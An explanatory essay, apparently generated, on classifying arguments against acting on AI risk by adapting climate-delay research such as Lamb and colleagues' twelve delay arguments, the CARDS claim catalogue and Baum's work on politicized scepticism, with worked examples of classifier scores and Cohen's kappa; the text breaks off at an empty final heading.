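# Classifying arguments against acting on AI risk with research on climate delay

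## Background: climate delay and the dispute over AI risk

Social scientists use the term "climate delay" for arguments that accept that the planet is warming and that this is dangerous, but give a reason for doing little about it, acting later, or leaving it to others. Researchers have catalogued these arguments, written software to find contrarian climate claims in text, and run experiments on how to answer them. Very similar arguments now appear in the dispute over AI risk, the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. How much of the climate research applies to AI risk is an open question.

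One objection to slowing down AI development is that if America slows down, China will not. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown, and CNN's Jake Tapper pressed Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, about it. Johnson answered, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

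President Donald Trump made a similar argument about climate on 1 June 2017, when he announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord. He complained that the accord let China "do whatever they want for 13 years", and that 14 days of Chinese emissions would wipe out the reductions expected from America in 2030, according to the White House transcript. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) quotes the speech as an example of the "free rider" excuse, the claim that other countries will take advantage of whoever acts first.

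The AI version of this argument could be better or worse than the climate version, and the resemblance between them cannot settle which. In both, the reasoning is that we lose something by acting alone and that, because our rival will not act, we do little good or even do harm. That reasoning is not a fallacy, and Lamb and colleagues treat free riding as a real problem for any fair climate agreement. Whether the conclusion holds depends on the facts, which differ between the two cases. Greenhouse gases add up, so a tonne that America does not emit is a tonne less in the air whatever China does (unless the factory moves abroad), and a country that acts alone still gets a small benefit. AI may be different. If the danger lies in whichever developer first builds a system that nobody can control, a pause by the more careful developer could achieve nothing, or could give a less careful one the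 lead. If the danger lies in accidents with a country's own systems, that country gains some protection by slowing down even if its rival does not.

Speakers also assert that China will not slow down, usually without defending the claim. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who want major economies to coordinate on AI. They see both the American call for a slowdown and the refusal to slow down as ways of containing China. State media is weak evidence of what agreement Beijing would sign. Still, Johnson also thought that Trump and Xi Jinping needed to "make commitments to one another", though he rejected a transnational regulator.

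Johnson's position was narrower than the slogan. He told reporters that AI companies could regulate themselves, but in the same conversation he said that independent auditors and transparency were needed. Anyone who classifies his position as "delay" because of the line about China also has to account for his call for auditors.

### Denial and delay

Denial means rejecting the existence, cause or seriousness of a danger despite strong evidence, as in "Humans are not warming the planet." A delay argument accepts that evidence. For example, the British health secretary Matt Hancock did not dispute climate science when he said that people should not fly less, because technology such as electric planes would bring emissions down.

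In *How ‘discourses of delay’ are used to slow climate action*, Lamb and colleagues (2020) distinguish delay from denial, from doubt about how bad the effects of warming will be, and from personal attacks on scientists, though they note that campaigners often combine them. They list twelve delay arguments, which are harder to handle than denial because any democracy has to argue about who should act, how fast, and who pays. Lamb and colleagues grant that every delay argument contains some truth, and add that the arguments probably would not work otherwise.

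The scheme is not entirely consistent about motive. Lamb and colleagues say that they mean to describe the arguments without attributing motives, and that speakers may offer them in good faith. Yet they also write that policy statements can become delay if they "purposefully evade responsibility", and Lamb's summary covers statements with "the purpose, or effect" of limiting action. A label that covers both makes it easy to see that a statement has the effect of limiting action and then accuse the speaker of intending it.

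### The tobacco strategy and its heirs

Industry campaigns to cast doubt on science are older than the climate dispute. In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met because scientific findings about smoking might lead the government to curb it. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recounts that they decided to ask for more evidence rather than dispute the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became a corporate mantra. In 1964 the US Surgeon General published a landmark report on cigarettes and disease. Five years later, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a private memo describing the strategy.

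In the standard history, *Merchants of Doubt*, Oreskes and Conway (2010) write that the industry's key insight was that one could "use normal scientific uncertainty to undermine the status of actual scientific knowledge". Campaigners don't need to lie, because every active science has open questions that they can present as though nothing were settled. Michaels (2020) explains in *Science for Sale* that companies prefer to debate the science because it is easier and more effective for them than debating the policy.

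Oreskes recalls in *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, that the original "merchants of doubt" were four prominent physicists who had made their names on American weapons and rocketry during the Cold War. They were not climate scientists, but they attacked climate science, as they had earlier attacked the science on tobacco. According to NYU's review of *Merchants of Doubt*, Oreskes and Conway put political ideology ahead of money as the motive. This matters for any attempt to judge motives, because people driven by ideology may well believe what they say.

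Fossil-fuel interests used the same method on acid rain and then on global warming, in at least one case while a company's own scientists confirmed the climate findings. Later, they relied more on delay arguments. In 2017 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby group, ran television advertisements during the Super Bowl and in prime time. Lamb describes one that set dozens of images of workers and jobs beside claims of rising efficiency and falling emissions. A viewer could accept these claims without doubting that the planet is warming. A plausible explanation for the shift is that the science had become hard to attack, so the industry argued about policy instead.

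### What acting on AI risk means in late 2026

Acting on AI risk can mean safety research, testing, disclosure rules, audits, licensing, or slowing development. These measures differ enormously in cost, and a strong objection to one may be irrelevant to another.

American states have so far placed light requirements on AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) lists its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue as publishing a framework and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits,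 starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). The European Union, by contrast, has postponed the duties that its AI Act places on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

None of the three state laws requires anyone to slow down. "China will not stop" is an argument against a moratorium, and turning it into an argument against publishing a safety framework takes several more steps.

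Congress has passed no comparable federal law. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). After the November midterms, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard was possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

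### Baum's comparison of 2018

*Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, a 2018 paper by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, is the first sustained attempt to compare doubt about AI with doubt about the harms of tobacco and about climate change. Baum defines superintelligence as AI much smarter than humans and takes no side on whether the sceptics are right.

The paper's central distinction is between two kinds of public doubt. Intellectual scepticism is meant to improve understanding of the topic, while politicized scepticism serves some other goal, such as keeping regulators away from a profitable product. The same sentence can serve both purposes at once, and Baum admits that the distinction is not always clear.

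There are several reasons to expect corporations to exploit doubt about AI as they did doubt about smoking. Large corporations could build superintelligence and would have money at stake if governments restricted it. They could also draw on plenty of honest scepticism that already existed. The uncertainty would last, because nobody can run the decisive experiment on a technology that does not exist yet. Baum thought experts were less likely to agree about AI than about climate change, because climate projections rest on fairly simple physics, parts of which a student can demonstrate in a laboratory, while AI projections rest on notions of intelligence, which is not simple.

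He also thought that such a campaign could work better than its predecessors. Many of the relevant experts on AI are the people building it, which Baum compares to leaving the study of cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Computer scientists also had reasons to dislike grand predictions, having lived through "AI winters", periods when hype and funding collapsed. Some of the companies involved also run the search engines and social networks through which the public would follow the argument.

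Baum looked for the campaign and mostly did not find it. Sceptics were not buying advertisements, and they mostly did not attack scholars who worried about AI risk. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni apologized after publishing a quotation that compared the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump. Some academics did seem to be protecting their field's reputation, and some technology executives' scepticism suited their business, but Baum acknowledged that he had no documents showing motive. His evidence was a set of examples rather than a count, so the claim that little of the scepticism was politicized is only an informed impression of 2018.

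Baum anticipated that a company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental virtue. This complication did not arise with tobacco.

### What has changed

Super PACs, American political committees that may spend without limit on elections, paid for advertising in the 2026 midterms to influence AI policy. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes industry-backed committees that set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the spending for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) repeats the main figures. The two leading networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate,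 Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature and lost in June.

The $50.7 million mixes money for and against regulation, because Public First supports regulation. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that after the general election, in which most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, Public First spoke of "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Baum's term also covers spreading doubt about a danger, which is different from spending against a candidate. The spending proves an organized interest in the outcome, but not that any particular sceptic is insincere.

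The tone of the dispute has changed too. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning about world-ending consequences, the White House adviser David Sacks and others accused Coxon of coordinating with nonprofit groups hostile to the industry, which Coxon denied. Trump said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". The Wall Street Journal report *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) describes both episodes.

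But the AI dispute no longer sets an industry that doubts the risk against scientists who warn of it, as the tobacco dispute did. According to the same report, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis of Google's parent company, had just endorsed a coordinated slowdown, and more than 1,000 AI researchers had signed a statement for one. The cigarette executives who met in 1953 did not ask for a limit on cigarettes. Some critics, including AlgorithmWatch, think the AI executives' warnings are themselves a strategy. Others may see executives who want predictable rules. In *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) cites a Politico report that industry figures who had backed deregulation were asking for a formal framework by June, after the administration imposed ad hoc controls on their models.

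### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from answering one question with evidence that belongs to another. There are three:

- Is the objection correct?
- Does the speaker believe it?
- Does it slow action, whatever the speaker believes?

Whether the China objection is correct depends on China, on how the danger arises, and on the measure under discussion. Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) rightly treats it as an open question for experts. Johnson's party and the donors behind a super PAC are at most a reason to check the objection's premises carefully.

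We can judge whether speakers believe an argument by what they tell different audiences and whether they change the argument when the evidence changes. An argument can be correct even if the speaker uses it insincerely. Researchers did have open questions about smoking in 1953, so it was true in a sense that "more research is needed", but cigarette company executives were using that claim to stall.

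An argument's effect is a separate matter, since even sincere arguments can delay action. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, a commentary on Lamb and colleagues, points out that people who want climate action can also hold it up, for instance by insisting on transformational change to the exclusion of smaller steps. Slowing action is not always bad, however. Baum allowed that regulation might be counterproductive even if superintelligence is a major risk, in which case politicized scepticism could do some good by preventing it.

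The House draft from June is a complicated case. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If that criticism is correct and sincere, and it helps to defeat the bill, federal action on AI risk would come later, but the state laws that the bill would have overridden would stay in force.

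## Choosing a classification scheme and checking that coders agree

A safety campaigner and an industry lobbyist can oppose the same bill for opposite reasons, so a list of who opposes what reveals little about the dispute. Climate researchers classify arguments instead. Researchers studying AI risk can adapt the twelve delay arguments of Lamb and colleagues, or CARDS (Computer-Assisted Recognition of Denial and Skepticism), a longer list of contrarian climate claims with software that finds them in text. They can also use a 2026 catalogue of the ways AI companies influence their regulators. All three schemes depend on coders, who read each text and choose a label for it. If two coders often choose different labels for the same text, counts of those labels are not useful.

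### The twelve delay arguments

Lamb and nine co-authors first listed the delay arguments they had noticed themselves. They then refined the list using written testimony to the Massachusetts legislature from 2013 to 2018, and news and other media from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. They looked for what the arguments had in common and arrived at four questions. Someone who wants strong climate policy has to answer yes to all four, and a delay argument implies a no to at least one.

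| Question, and the family of arguments that answer no | Delay argument | What the speaker argues |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? (Redirect responsibility) | Individualism | Individuals should solve the problem through what they buy and do. |
| | Whataboutism | Others emit more, so they should act first. |
| | The "free rider" excuse | Others will take advantage of whoever acts first. |
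| Are transformative changes necessary? (Push non-transformative solutions) | Technological optimism | New technology will soon bring emissions down. |
| | Fossil fuel solutionism | The fossil fuel industry is part of the solution. |
| | All talk, little action | Our targets and recent progress show that we already lead. |
| | No sticks, just carrots | Policy should be voluntary, without taxes or bans. |
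| Is action desirable, given the costs? (Emphasize the downsides) | Appeal to social justice | Climate policy puts an unfair burden on workers, the poor or society at large. |
| | Appeal to well-being | Climate policy threatens basic livelihoods and living standards. |
| | Policy perfectionism | We must go slowly so as not to lose public support. |
| Is it still possible? (Surrender) | Change is impossible | Society cannot reorganize itself on the scale required. |
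| | Doomism | It is too late to prevent catastrophe. |

Some categories differ in degree. Lamb and colleagues describe the appeal to well-being as an extreme version of the appeal to social justice. They classified the German economy minister Peter Altmaier's warning that climate protection must not "jeopardize prosperity and jobs" as an appeal to social justice, and an oil-industry official's warning that people would starve if fossil fuel use ended tomorrow as an appeal to well-being. A coder could reasonably put a warning of mass unemployment in either category.

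Whataboutism and the free-rider excuse are also hard to separate. *State-level climate obstruction and discourses of climate delay* (2025), a study of Arizona hearings on two energy bills, merges them because they overlap so much. Its example of whataboutism is Donald Trump's complaint that America would have to clean up its factories while China "could not care less". Lamb and colleagues had classified a very similar Trump remark as the free-rider excuse. The Arizona study also defines policy perfectionism differently, as insisting on flawless policies that everybody supports. Arguments about local pride and identity fitted none of the twelve labels, so the study proposes a new one. Lamb and colleagues had warned that their list might not be exhaustive.

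Deciding when an argument on the list counts as delay is harder, because worrying about jobs, for example, is a normal part of politics. Lamb and colleagues say that arguments become delay when they "misrepresent rather than clarify", stir up conflict instead of building consensus, or imply that action is impossible. To apply these criteria, a coder has to judge how fair the speaker has been. For appeals to social justice, Lamb and colleagues offer an easier test, whether the speaker also mentions the injustice of failing to act and the benefits of acting, such as better public health.

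The misrepresentation criterion works less well for AI than for climate. A coder can call a statement about warming a misrepresentation because the evidence on warming is strong. No comparable evidence establishes how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so a coder who marks an objection as misrepresentation may only be recording a personal opinion about the risk.

Lamb and colleagues also acknowledge that their article sets motive aside and does not show how often people use each argument, who uses it, or whether it changes anyone's mind. In *A brief history of Discourses of Climate Delay*, Lamb later wrote that the article appeared as a commentary because it contained no significant empirical research. He also accepted the criticism that it is not always obvious whether someone intends to delay, a problem that follow-up work on intent examines.

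### CARDS, a catalogue of contrarian claims

Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, relied much more on the opponents' own words. They started with a list of climate myths from the website Skeptical Science and claims from earlier research. Three of the researchers then read thousands of random paragraphs from conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs, adding, merging and rewording claims until the list stopped changing much.

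The result has five top categories:

- global warming is not happening
- humans are not causing it
- its effects are not bad
- climate solutions won't work
- climate science and the climate movement are unreliable

The next level has 27 narrower claims, and the level below that has another 49. For example, "solutions won't work" contains "clean energy technology won't work", which contains the claim that carbon capture is unproven. Unlike Lamb and colleagues' list, CARDS covers both denial and much of delay, so researchers can use it to track a shift from one to the other.

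Coan and colleagues trained software on paragraphs that people had labelled, then ran it on 255,449 documents that 20 think tanks and 33 blogs had published between 1998 and 2020. In the early years the think tanks attacked climate solutions about as often as they attacked climate science and scientists. After 2008 they consistently attacked solutions more often. The blogs attacked the science most throughout, though their attacks on policy also increased.

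The peak came in the second quarter of 2009, when the House of Representatives was drafting and narrowly passing the Waxman-Markey bill to cap emissions. In that quarter, the claim that climate policies are harmful made up over 40% of contrarian claims from think tanks. Think tanks generally made this claim more often when a bill appeared and again before a floor vote. One would expect this timing from a campaign to stop a bill, but also from people who honestly think the bill is bad, since there is little point in attacking a bill that nobody has proposed.

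Think tanks that got more of their money from ten key conservative donors devoted a larger share of their claims to attacking the science and scientists, and a smaller share to attacking solutions. This correlation is based on only 14 think tanks, but it is a reason not to assume that donors pay for policy arguments rather than attacks on science.

A CARDS label records that a text contains a claim, not whether the claim is true or well reasoned. Coan and colleagues say that most of the claims denying warming, its human cause or its harm contain known fallacies, but that others are facts that mislead only when someone draws the wrong conclusion from them. For example, it may be cold today, but that has no bearing on whether the planet is warming. Mainstream experts also make a few of the claims, including the one about carbon capture. Assessing the reasoning requires a separate logic check,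 and Flack, Cook and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Identifying Flawed Reasoning in Contrarian Claims about Climate Change*.

Coan and colleagues think that experts share few of the claims on their list. Experts would probably share a large part of a list built the same way from the writings of people who oppose AI regulation, because they disagree much more about AI risk than about climate change.

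### How well software finds delay claims

Researchers grade such software on precision, the share of its labels that are right, and recall, the share of the real cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a perfect classifier scores 1. A "macro" F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories, counting rare categories as much as common ones.

The 2021 software had a macro F1 of 0.79. It was better at denial than at delay:

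| Claim | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is not happening | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Climate impacts are not bad | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Climate solutions won't work | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| – Climate policies are harmful | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| – Climate policies are ineffective or flawed | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of cases the software reports for each real one. For "policies are ineffective" that is 0.44 / 0.88, so the software reported half as many cases as there were. If it made similar errors on the full collection, Coan and colleagues' history understates how much of the contrarian output was about policy.

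The software also needed texts already identified as coming from contrarian sources, because it could not reliably distinguish contrarian statements from mainstream ones on the same subject. *Augmented CARDS* (2024) adds a first step that separates contrarian tweets from the rest before sorting them, and applies the method to about 5 million climate tweets. Over half of the misinformation tweets contained personal attacks or conspiracy theories, according to Skeptical Science's *New paper about detecting climate misinformation on Twitter/X*. Think tanks mostly argued about policy, so the share of delay arguments in any count depends heavily on which sources the researcher examines.

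More recent classifiers use large language models. In *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) applied one to speeches in the US Congress from 1994 to 2023. A growing proportion of the speeches criticized the costs of climate solutions, and Republicans were about 12 times more likely than Democrats to make contrarian claims. The team has also revised the scheme. exec3ds' *CARDS-Qwen3.5*, a version of the classifier that anyone can download, has more than 100 claims under seven top categories. Two of these, "climate solutions are harmful or unnecessary" and "we need fossil fuels", cover much of what Lamb and colleagues call delay.

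C3DS's *CARDS-Qwen3.5-27B-FP8*, from the same research group at the University of Exeter, reached a macro F1 of 0.77 on the top categories in 1,436 test texts, level with the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7. This score is not comparable with the 0.79 from 2021 because both the categories and the test texts have changed. It also averages over denial and delay.

The closest thing to a score for delay alone comes from the group's classifier for arguments against wind energy. On 773 texts, of which 436 opposed wind energy, C3DS's *Windy-Qwen3.5-27B-FP8* detected opposition with an F1 of about 0.90, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did almost as well. Identifying which claims an opponent was making was much harder. On the opposing texts, the models in C3DS's *Windy-Qwen3.5-27B* scored from 0.61 to 0.69. Classifying delay arguments depends on this harder task.

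A single score can also hide poor performance on rare categories. In *ClimateSense at ClimateCheck 2026*, Ehrhart, Burel and Troncy (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the CARDS definitions and used it to label short climate claims. Its F1 was 0.84 when common categories counted for more and 0.58 when all categories counted equally. The first figure was higher because the model labelled 77% of the claims "not climate misinformation", a category that was easy to get right. Among its errors on the training data, missed contrarian claims were about twice as common as false alarms.

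Researchers need to recheck a classifier when they apply it to a new kind of text. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse*, trained one on 6,091 curated climate statements and used it to label TikTok comments, so they had two people check the labels on 100 of the comments. Moving from climate to AI is a much bigger change because the claims are different too. Newer models will probably score higher on all these tests, but the score only measures how well a model reproduces human labels, so a high score means little if the humans disagree with each other.

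### A scheme built for AI companies

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), classify something different. Regulatory capture means that an industry steers the bodies that regulate it towards its own benefit and away from the public's. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and combined these with research on the tobacco, oil and drug industries. They ended up with 27 mechanisms of corporate influence in five categories:

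- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions
- conflicts of interest, such as officials who move to companies they used to oversee
- market influence, such as setting technical standards without outsiders
- evading the law, including by misinterpreting it
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down harms

They then applied the scheme to 100 news articles and found 249 instances. In 49 of the articles, they also found narratives that people used to justify the influence. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. National interest, which includes warnings about "falling behind" in an AI race, was third, followed by competitiveness in 12. A rarer narrative, which accepts that AI needs rules but wants the technology to mature first, is the closest to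 a delay argument.

The counts depend on which articles Birhane and colleagues read. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a private forum where researchers shared news about AI regulation, and 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. The team says it did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

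The scheme treats narratives as justifications for capture and has no label for one that is correct. For instance, it lists "inconsistent rules" as a narrative, but California and New York do set different deadlines for reporting incidents, so a company that complains about this has a point, whatever its motive. The scheme is also poorly suited to classifying the arguments of an academic with no ties to industry who thinks that AI risk is overblown or that licensing would backfire. It covers privacy, copyright and labour law as well, so many of the 249 instances have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

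### Measuring agreement

Two members of the team separately coded each of the 100 articles. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and some but not all of the same mechanisms for 44. Exact agreement is hard to reach when there are 27 mechanisms and an article can contain several, but the coders had no mechanisms in common for the remaining 35 articles.

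Birhane and colleagues then settled the differences by discussion. Some were oversights, and others came from vague definitions. For example, one coder labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up "economic coercion of government" and the other did not, so the team narrowed that label to explicit threats. If they could not agree on a label, they dropped it. Discussion removes mistakes, but it cannot show that a different team would have chosen the same labels.

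Coders have to label the same texts separately so that researchers can measure how often they agree. The share of texts given the same label is a misleading measure, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

Suppose two coders sort 100 statements about AI policy as delay or not delay, with this result:

| | Coder B: delay | Coder B: not delay | Total |
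|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: delay | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Coder A: not delay | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 statements, so raw agreement is 0.70. Each coder says "delay" 55% of the time. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "delay" on 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of the statements and "not delay" on 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.505. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

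(0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common rule of thumb in content analysis is to require a kappa of at least 0.8, or about 0.67 for tentative conclusions. These cut-offs are conventions, but 0.39 is well below both.

A kappa this low doesn't support the claim that 55% of the statements are delay. Both coders see delay in 40 statements and at least one sees it in 70, so the share could be anything from 40% to 70%. The disputed statements could also easily account for a difference between groups, such as 60% for executives and 50% for academics. Nobody should train software on these labels, or use one coder's label to tell a named person that they are stalling. The 30 disputed statements can still help show which definition is unclear. After rewriting it, the coders should test it on new statements, because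 they have already discussed the old ones.

Raw agreement is most misleading when the label is rare. In the first round of coding for CARDS, 93% of the paragraphs contained no explicit contrarian claim. Two coders who each labeled a random 7% of the paragraphs as contrarian would agree on 87% of all the paragraphs (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07), but their kappa would be zero.

Coan and colleagues first tried the task with 60 undergraduates, who agreed little. Their average kappa was 0.19, and their best category reached only 0.3. The team then split the long menu of claims into three shorter ones and replaced the students with 30 volunteers from Skeptical Science, who knew the subject and trained before they started. At least three volunteers coded each paragraph without seeing who had written it, and the team used the majority's choice.

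The volunteers also coded 120 paragraphs for which the team already had the answers. They were right at least 95% of the time on four of the five categories, and 86% of the time on attacks on science and the climate movement. But on the 20 paragraphs that contained no contrarian claim, they were right only half the time. People who debunk climate myths in their spare time apparently tend to see myths where there are none. A majority vote corrects one coder's mistake but does much less to correct a tendency that most coders share.

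High agreement between coders would not rule out bias, because coders who share a bias agree with each other. Lamb and colleagues want stronger climate policy, and Birhane and colleagues call for governments to treat regulatory capture as an emergency. Shared bias matters less for outright climate denial, where the evidence can settle who is right. For AI risk, the coders should include people who are worried about it and people who are not, with kappa calculated within each group and between the two. If kappa is high within the groups but low between them, the label "delay" mostly reflects what the coders think of AI risk.

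It also helps to give coders options between yes and no. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a study of more than 13,000 climate messages that members of Congress posted on X in 2021. The researchers placed the messages on a spectrum from active obstruction to concrete advocacy and found a large "murky middle". Coders limited to yes or no would have had to divide that middle, and would probably have done so differently. Mike Johnson's mixed position on AI regulation would probably fall in the middle of a similar spectrum.

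### Which scheme for which job

Lamb and colleagues' scheme suits someone sorting a few dozen objections by hand, for example from a hearing or debate. Its four questions apply to AI almost unchanged and are quick to learn. They also help identify what a reply has to address, because someone who doubts that action is possible needs a different answer from someone who thinks it costs too much. The twelve narrower labels need more care because some overlap, and "fossil fuel solutionism" has to become something like "AI companies will solve the safety problem themselves."

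CARDS is the model to follow for tracking thousands of texts over the years, for instance to see whether objections to AI regulation cluster around votes as climate objections did in 2009. Its list of climate claims can't be reused for AI, so someone would have to write a new list and have people label a lot of text, including ordinary statements that make no objection. The new list should draw on both supporters and opponents of regulation, or the software will learn to recognize which side a text comes from instead of which argument it makes.

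Birhane and colleagues' mechanisms are for studying what companies do, such as whom they fund and meet, so they are a poor guide to an individual's argument. "China will overtake us" would be a free-rider excuse in the climate delay scheme but a "national interest" narrative in theirs, which implies that the speaker is making excuses for corporate influence.

The most practical way to sort objections to acting on AI risk is to combine two schemes. The first three CARDS categories, reworded for AI, can cover objections based on doubt about the danger, and Lamb and colleagues' four questions can cover objections to acting even if the danger is real. Until coders from both camps have tested the combination and agreed closely on how to apply it, researchers can use its labels to organize a discussion, but not as evidence of how much of the opposition is delay.

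## Collecting objections and stating them in full

To classify objections to acting on AI risk, researchers first need a list of them, worded in a way that the people who hold them would accept. If the list leaves out the best objections or makes them sound foolish, coders may agree with each other completely and still misrepresent the objectors' views. Two published surveys offer dozens of objections to start from. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety and considers the danger grave, wrote one and co-wrote the other.

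### Two lists written by one side

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, named 35 objections in six categories and answered most of them in a few sentences each.

| Category | Objections named | Example | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | Superintelligence is too far off to worry about. | Making it safe may take even longer. |
| Technical | 13 | We can always turn it off. | People cannot simply turn off computer viruses, which are far less capable. |
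| AI safety | 5 | Nobody can do safety research before superintelligence exists. | Researchers have already published a lot of it. |
| Ethical | 4 | If smarter beings replace us, so much the better. | Most people disagree. |
| Biased | 6 | Most AI researchers are not worried. | That misreports their views, and a majority can be wrong. |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | Regulation will prevent any problems. | Laws against hacking and spam have worked badly. |

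The label "biased" is a judgement about the speaker, while the other labels mostly describe what an objection is about. Yampolskiy applies it to the worry that safety work would slow a project down and let less careful rivals win. That is close to the China objection, which could be correct no matter who raises it. The list also has few objections to particular measures. It omits, for example, the argument that licensing would protect big companies from competition.

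Yampolskiy defines denial of AI risk as doubt that "contradicts the scientific consensus". Yet when sceptics say that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that the majority view is irrelevant, because 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it did. A commenter on an online forum pointed out the inconsistency when the preprint appeared. Whether expert opinion counts as evidence can't depend on which side it favours. The consensus Yampolskiy has in mind is also largely that of the AI safety community, which many people join because they are already worried.

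He answers people who think superintelligence is almost certainly impossible by saying that even a tiny probability counts for a lot when multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe". This argument proves too much, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. A one-in-a-billion chance that safety research causes a catastrophe would therefore count as much as a one-in-two chance that it prevents one.

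Yampolskiy also calls some arguments "so weak they are not worth describing" and gives only their names, such as Einstein's Cat. The name comes from a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. He joked that Einstein could not have reasoned an unwilling cat into its carrier, to argue that great intelligence may not bring control over less intelligent creatures. Yampolskiy acknowledges that he is biased, since AI safety researchers benefit when their field flourishes.

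*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with the same main title, separates "denialists", who dismiss the danger, from "skeptics", who accept that AI could do harm but doubt how much. The distinction is less clear than it looks, because the survey attributes to denialists the view that AI's benefits far outweigh its risks, and somebody can believe that and still take the risks seriously.

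They then sort denialist and sceptical arguments together, "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". With section titles such as "Crux of Time Illusion", they declare an objection wrong before they state it, and they have no category for one that turns out to be right. The section on time oddly cites Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, for putting the chance that things go well by default at 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that they don't. That risk would be alarming in a bridge or a vaccine. An opponent of regulation could write an equally long survey of worried people's arguments under headings like "The Extrapolation Illusion", and coders could not rely on either survey.

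### Making the list fairer

*Deconstructing climate misinformation to identify reasoning errors* (Cook, Ellerton and Kinkead, 2018) advises anyone analysing climate denial to look for claims that contrarians have actually made, and to address them as presented. The same rule works for AI. Researchers can use the two surveys to find the original speeches, papers and interviews. They should add testimony from hearings, submissions to regulators, and criticism from safety researchers who oppose a particular measure. For each objection, they should record the original wording, the speaker, the date and the measure being criticised.

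The date of an objection matters because people change their minds and technology changes. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was wiping them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that he was thinking of malicious use. The objection that AI cannot generate novel plans was already weak in 2021, and few informed critics would make it now.

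A list of accurate quotations can still be unfair. Yampolskiy reprints remarks that the computer scientist Stuart Russell collected from AI researchers, including one that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Letting that remark represent everyone who thinks superhuman AI may be harmless would be a caricature. It is better to name each objection by its content, such as "superintelligence is too far off to justify work on it now", and to ask someone who holds it whether the wording is right.

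### The logic check, step by step

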